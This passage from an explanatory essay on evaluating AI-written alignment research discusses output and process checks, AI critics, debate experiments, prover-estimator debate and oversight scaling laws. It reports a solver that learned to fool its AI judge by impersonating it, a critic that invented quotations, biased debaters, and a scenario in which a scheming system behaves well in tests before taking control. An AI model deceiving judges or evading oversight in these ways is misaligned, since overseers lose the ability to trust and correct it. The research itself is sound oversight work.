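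Chen and colleagues suggest using AI to find what the benchmarks miss. Given a few examples of a new failure, a system could build a realistic test for it. Another system could study earlier generations of models and learn to predict which new failures the next generation will have. People might learn from its predictions about problems they would otherwise overlook. But it would learn only from failures that somebody eventually noticed in the earlier models, because researchers would have no examples of the ones that everyone missed.

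## Can AI help, or trust in the researcher, make up for weak human checking?

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating research: an output check, which examines the work itself, and a process check, which examines how far people can trust whoever or whatever produced it. In his example, someone who doubts a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics or find out who wrote and reviewed the book. Most judgements combine the two checks. A detective believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence.

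If people can't judge AI-written alignment research well enough by reading it, they could get help from other AI systems or look for reasons to trust the system that wrote it.

### Smaller questions and AI critics

Some improvements to checking need no AI. Bowkis and colleagues mention choosing and training reviewers carefully, making agents point out their most important decisions, and holding structured discussions among experts. They doubt these will be enough, because human judgement has limits however well people organise it. Scalable oversight supplements that judgement with help from AI.

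One method is to split a judgement into parts. A reviewer who can't judge a whole safety assessment may still be able to tell whether one of its experiments used a fair comparison. People can answer some of these smaller questions and train AI systems to answer the rest as they would, although the systems will copy their mistakes too. For a few important decisions, a company could also pay for a large team of AI systems to work for a long time, then train a cheaper system to reach the same verdicts.

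Another method is to have an AI critic look for faults. AI critics can handle a large volume of work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers under full review at a large AI conference in less than a day. It is less certain that critics notice the faults that matter. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested this with experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers. They altered each proposal so that the experiment would no longer support its claim, typically changing 2% of a text of about 1,050 words. They then showed an AI model both versions and asked it to choose the sounder one.

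The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a success only if the model chose correctly both times. A model that guessed would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons but succeeded on only 43% of the pairs, because its choice often changed with the order. The researchers had removed pairs that were easy for some models. Human validators' checks suggested that about 86% of the items were valid, so even a perfect critic might not have scored 100%.

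The models made familiar mistakes, often preferring the altered proposal because it was more specific, followed common practice or was open about its weaknesses. One model detected that a proposal leaked information it shouldn't have, but still preferred it because it disclosed the leak. The task was also easier than real reviewing because the models could rely on one of the two proposals being worse, whereas a critic of a real paper has no sound version to compare it with.

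### A debate over a flawed paper

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, usually a person or a weaker AI. Each system wins if the judge sides with it, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.

To see how this could help, suppose an AI agent has written a paper claiming that a new training method cuts the rate at which a model deceives its users from 20% to 10%. The tests covered 1,000 conversations before the training and another 1,000 after it. The judge is an alignment researcher who has an hour, but checking the paper, its code and its records thoroughly would take weeks.

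The system defending the paper first summarises the result. The opposing system has read all the records and could list fifty small complaints, but the judge would probably dismiss most of them, so it raises only one, that the paper left out every conversation in which the model gave no clear answer. There were no such conversations before training and 500 after it, so the 10% is 50 deceptive answers among the 500 conversations that remained.

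The defender replies that researchers often leave out unclear answers, and that an unclear answer isn't a lie. The critic says that many of the omitted answers were misleading. The judge now has to decide only whether some particular conversations are misleading, rather than whether the whole paper is right, and can read those conversations.

A program picks 20 of the 500 missing conversations at random, and the judge finds 12 of them misleading. If the rest are similar, about 300 of the 500 were deceptive. The trained model therefore deceived people in about 350 of 1,000 conversations, or 35%. The sample is small, but even the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 23%. The training seems to have made the model more deceptive, and the judge rejects the paper.

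The debate saved the judge weeks of work. But the critic had to find the flaw, the flaw had to be reducible to something the judge could examine, and the judge had to recognise a misleading answer.

### Experiments on debate

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about a long passage that the judge couldn't see. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. AI judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. But the debaters could quote from the passage, so they gave the judges information as well as arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. People who review alignment research can usually see the paper and the data too, but may not understand what is wrong with them.

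Elasky and colleagues therefore showed their judges everything. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no clear difference.

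The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

People can also use debate to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems using verdicts from a weaker AI judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic that attacked the solution. The solver's reward was its share of the judge's votes, and the critic received the rest.

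Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or another participant in about 90% of its answers. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, which was only 4.7 points. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy didn't collapse later in training, because developers who lack correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

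The critic also learned some bad behaviors. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Critics trained using the correct answers could learn to tell which solutions were wrong, but they were slow to learn how to convince the judge. An AI that detects a flaw in a paper might also struggle to convince a human reviewer of it.

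*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on people. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each defending one of two statements. Across five experiments, 507 people chose a statement before and after the exchange. About half began with a correct belief about the general topic.

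| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped people, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the difference they found there could easily be due to chance. The comparison with a single adviser is also biased towards debate, because the researchers made the adviser defend the false statement half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier experiments showing an advantage for debate used the same arrangement.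 Elasky and colleagues avoided it by letting the proposer argue for its own answer.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that debaters could win over some human judges by slanting their presentation, whether or not they were defending the truth.

Adding more judges had mixed results. Voting worked well for people in Carro and colleagues' experiments, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges scored 89.61%, and its best single judge scored 89.55%. The best judges mostly made the same mistakes.

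The gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees may matter more than any of these details. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured the effect of this gap in four games between an overseer and a stronger system: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden weaknesses in code, and a war game. They compared players using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate and less than 14% of the time in each of the other games. Success fell further as the gap grew.

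When each system oversees only a slightly stronger one, the capability gap at each step stays small, but the risk of failure accumulates. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of ten steps works only about 60% of the time.

All of this evidence comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

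### Judgements that stay hard, and flaws nobody can find

The debate over the flawed paper ended well because the judge could settle it by reading 20 conversations. A debate over the earlier deception detector, which an agent built from lies told on instruction, would be harder to settle. A critic could say that other lies might look different inside the model, and the defender could say that they probably look the same. The judge would understand both arguments but could not read anything that showed who was right.

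Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen often. For example, experts may still disagree about how far the results of an experiment on a model organism apply to a real system, even when they consider that question on its own. Splitting up the work still helps if people can judge each part better than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

Carlsmith has a similar doubt. He imagines a huge team of ordinary online workers trying to evaluate new string theory research. They would probably fail even if they divided the evaluation into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate. He adds that judging an alignment MVP's work should be easier, because experts would be reviewing the work of something close to a peer.

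Another problem with debate concerns long arguments. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and each of those on another ten. Without debate, the judge would have to check all 1,000 basic claims to be sure of the conclusion. In a debate, the critic picks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge has to check only one basic claim. This works only if the critic knows where the flaw is.

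A dishonest debater could construct an argument with 1,000 plausible steps, one of them false, so that neither side can tell which one it is. The critic might be confident that the conclusion is wrong, but whichever step it attacked would almost certainly be sound, so the judge would side with the dishonest debater. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and a colleague proposed prover-estimator debate as a solution in 2025. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover must then challenge one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim.

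The estimator can now doubt the conclusion without finding the flaw. For example, it could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A prover that doesn't know which step is false can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent.

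The most important assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. The argument with 1,000 steps isn't stable. If the estimator raised each probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, the chance that all the steps are true would rise from 37% to about 90%, and no judge could reliably tell such similar estimates apart. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on such fine differences, and some true conclusions may not have one. The proof also assumes that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. To use the method for training, developers would also have to assume that training finds the strategies described in the proof.

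The calculation with 1,000 steps also assumed the steps were independent, but the findings behind a safety assessment usually aren't. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, say that existing methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way to combine probabilities when the same hidden assumption could affect several of them. They suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. Another agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and its success would measure how much the new studies had preserved. People would have fewer connections between studies to consider, but a false assumption behind the original research could survive in the new studies.

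### Trusting the system that did the research

Process checks become more important when people can't judge the work itself. Carlsmith describes them as a question about generalisation, which here means whether an AI system that does good, honest research wherever people can check it will do the same where they can't.

One way to find out is to study how systems behave. Suppose people can judge physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence about how a system trained on both levels would do on level 3. The weak-to-strong experiments addressed a related question, and the agents' methods carried over to new tasks only unevenly. Carlsmith also imagines AI agents running enormous numbers of behavioural tests, finding patterns in the results and working out how different kinds of training change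 them.

A more ambitious idea is to train a system to imitate one excellent researcher so closely that people would trust it to act like that researcher on new problems. Nobody knows whether this would work, or whether any researcher has written enough to train such a system.

People can also examine a model's internal activity or read its written reasoning. If they could tell from this that the system was trying its hardest to do what they wanted, they would have strong evidence about work they couldn't evaluate. Even ruling out a few kinds of deception would help. But they would still need evidence that the system was good at that kind of research.

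Scheming causes more trouble for process checks than for output checks, because a system that wants people to trust it can behave well in every test. Carlsmith restates a critic's similar objection that developers might train a system that seeks people's approval above everything else. It would do good work until it was powerful enough to take control and secure the approval for itself. No amount of training on ordinary tasks would correct this, because developers can't let a system take over and then penalise it for doing so.

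### Does confirming the prediction need the missing check?

Process checks seem circular. People use them because they can't judge a certain kind of work, but to confirm that good behaviour carries over to that work, they would have to judge whether the work was good.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a company that wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. The company can't reliably judge such designs, so it trains the agent on a related task with known answers, predicting how models will score on existing honesty tests. To predict well, the agent may have to learn a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent could become excellent at predicting the results of bad tests. The company couldn't detect this from the agent's predictions, and it can't reliably judge the agent's designs.

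They see two possible solutions. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict how a system will behave on work that nobody can judge, or people could get better at judging the work, perhaps through scalable oversight. Neither completely avoids the original difficulty. The theory would itself be a hard piece of alignment research that somebody would have to check, and scalable oversight has the limits described above.

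Still, people can learn something by holding back answers they already have. They could train a system on physics problems at levels 1 and 2, write down how they expect it to do at level 3, and only then use what they know to mark its level 3 answers. Kenton and colleagues similarly kept the correct answers out of debate training and used them only to measure the results. If researchers repeated this kind of prediction test in many subjects, they would learn how often their predictions about generalisation were right.

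Suppose they made 50 such predictions and all 50 came true. With 95% confidence, the method would fail in no more than about 6% of similar cases. But people could judge the work in all 50 cases, and they want to rely on the method in cases where they can't, which may not be similar. This difference might not matter much if the system has no hidden aims, and Carlsmith thinks behavioural evidence about such systems could be extremely powerful. But it matters more than any other difference if the system behaves well only when people can catch it misbehaving.

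### Carlsmith's two stages

Carlsmith proposes that people automate experimental alignment research first, because they can judge it better than conceptual research. AI agents would then run huge numbers of experiments on the checking methods. The agents could find out which kinds of debate lead uninformed judges to the truth, how behaviour on easy tasks predicts behaviour on hard ones, and what a model's internals reveal about its motives. People would use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual research.

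This order is sensible because an experiment on a checking method can have a right answer, so agents would have a score to improve. The agents could also try far more kinds of debate than human researchers have time for. Carlsmith adds that automated experiments would be valuable even if nobody managed to build an alignment MVP, because they could reveal dangers that persuade people to slow down.

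It is harder to run such experiments on conceptual research, where people often don't know or don't agree on the right answer. Carlsmith suggests several substitutes:

- Researchers could test whether a checking method identifies the objections that philosophers agree are strong.
- Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI help enables those people to catch them.
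- An AI system whose training data stop at a certain date could forecast later events, which the researchers already know about.
- Researchers could build a simple simulated society, ask AI systems to predict its future, and then run the simulation to find out.

These experiments would all produce useful evidence, but they couldn't settle whether a method that catches planted mistakes in philosophy would also catch a mistaken idea of what it means for an AI to be honest. Somebody would have to decide that, and it is a conceptual judgement too.

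The plan also relies heavily on the first stage going well. If agents designed a hundred tests of debate that included only flaws a judge could recognise once someone pointed them out, debate would look better than it is. People would then rely on it too much when evaluating conceptual work.

Carlsmith acknowledges that this research might show that even the best forms of scalable oversight don't help much, in which case people would have to depend more on process checks. A company would be much better off knowing this before it handed over the work. So his proposal doesn't fully escape the circle, but it could greatly reduce how much people have to judge without help or evidence.

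### Tests with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of difficult research questions with known answers. The first is work that only specialists can judge. Novices evaluate the work with AI help, and specialists then check whether the novices were right. The novices stand in for today's alignment researchers, and the AI for a system that knows more than those researchers do.

Suppose novices judge 60% of research claims correctly alone and 75% with AI help, while specialists judge 90% correctly, so the help closes half of the gap. Carlsmith proposes a demanding version of this test, in which physicists who don't know string theory use an AI to reproduce new results in that field. Carro and colleagues' experiment resembles a simpler version, since its participants weren't experts in the topics and the researchers knew which statements were true. However, the participants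 didn't have to judge a long piece of research.

Researchers could make the test more adversarial by telling one AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and asking people to find them with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues want a record of which kinds of error get past each method of review, and how serious those errors are. This would be more useful to a company than a single success rate, because the company could keep people working on the tasks where serious errors often got through.

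The other source is finished research that a model wasn't trained on, as in Clymer's test. People already know the answer, so they can check whether a method of scalable oversight would have led them to it. Developers soon train new models on recent papers, so the supply of suitable research is limited. Bowkis and colleagues suggest running some of these experiments on older, weaker models, for which more of the published research is still new. Results from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones, though, and Engels and colleagues' results give a reason to expect stronger models to be harder to oversee.

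Both kinds of test rely on human experts for the correct answers, and those experts could all share a mistaken belief. On questions that no person can answer, even the best alignment researchers are novices, and there are no specialists to check their work.

For these reasons, the tests are better at ruling out methods than at showing that they are safe to rely on. If novices with AI help still approve bad research that specialists reject, a company has little reason to think its specialists would do better using the same method on research beyond their own understanding. If the novices do well, the company has learned that the method can work across the gap in knowledge between novices and specialists, but it still has to estimate how much wider the gap its specialists face will be.
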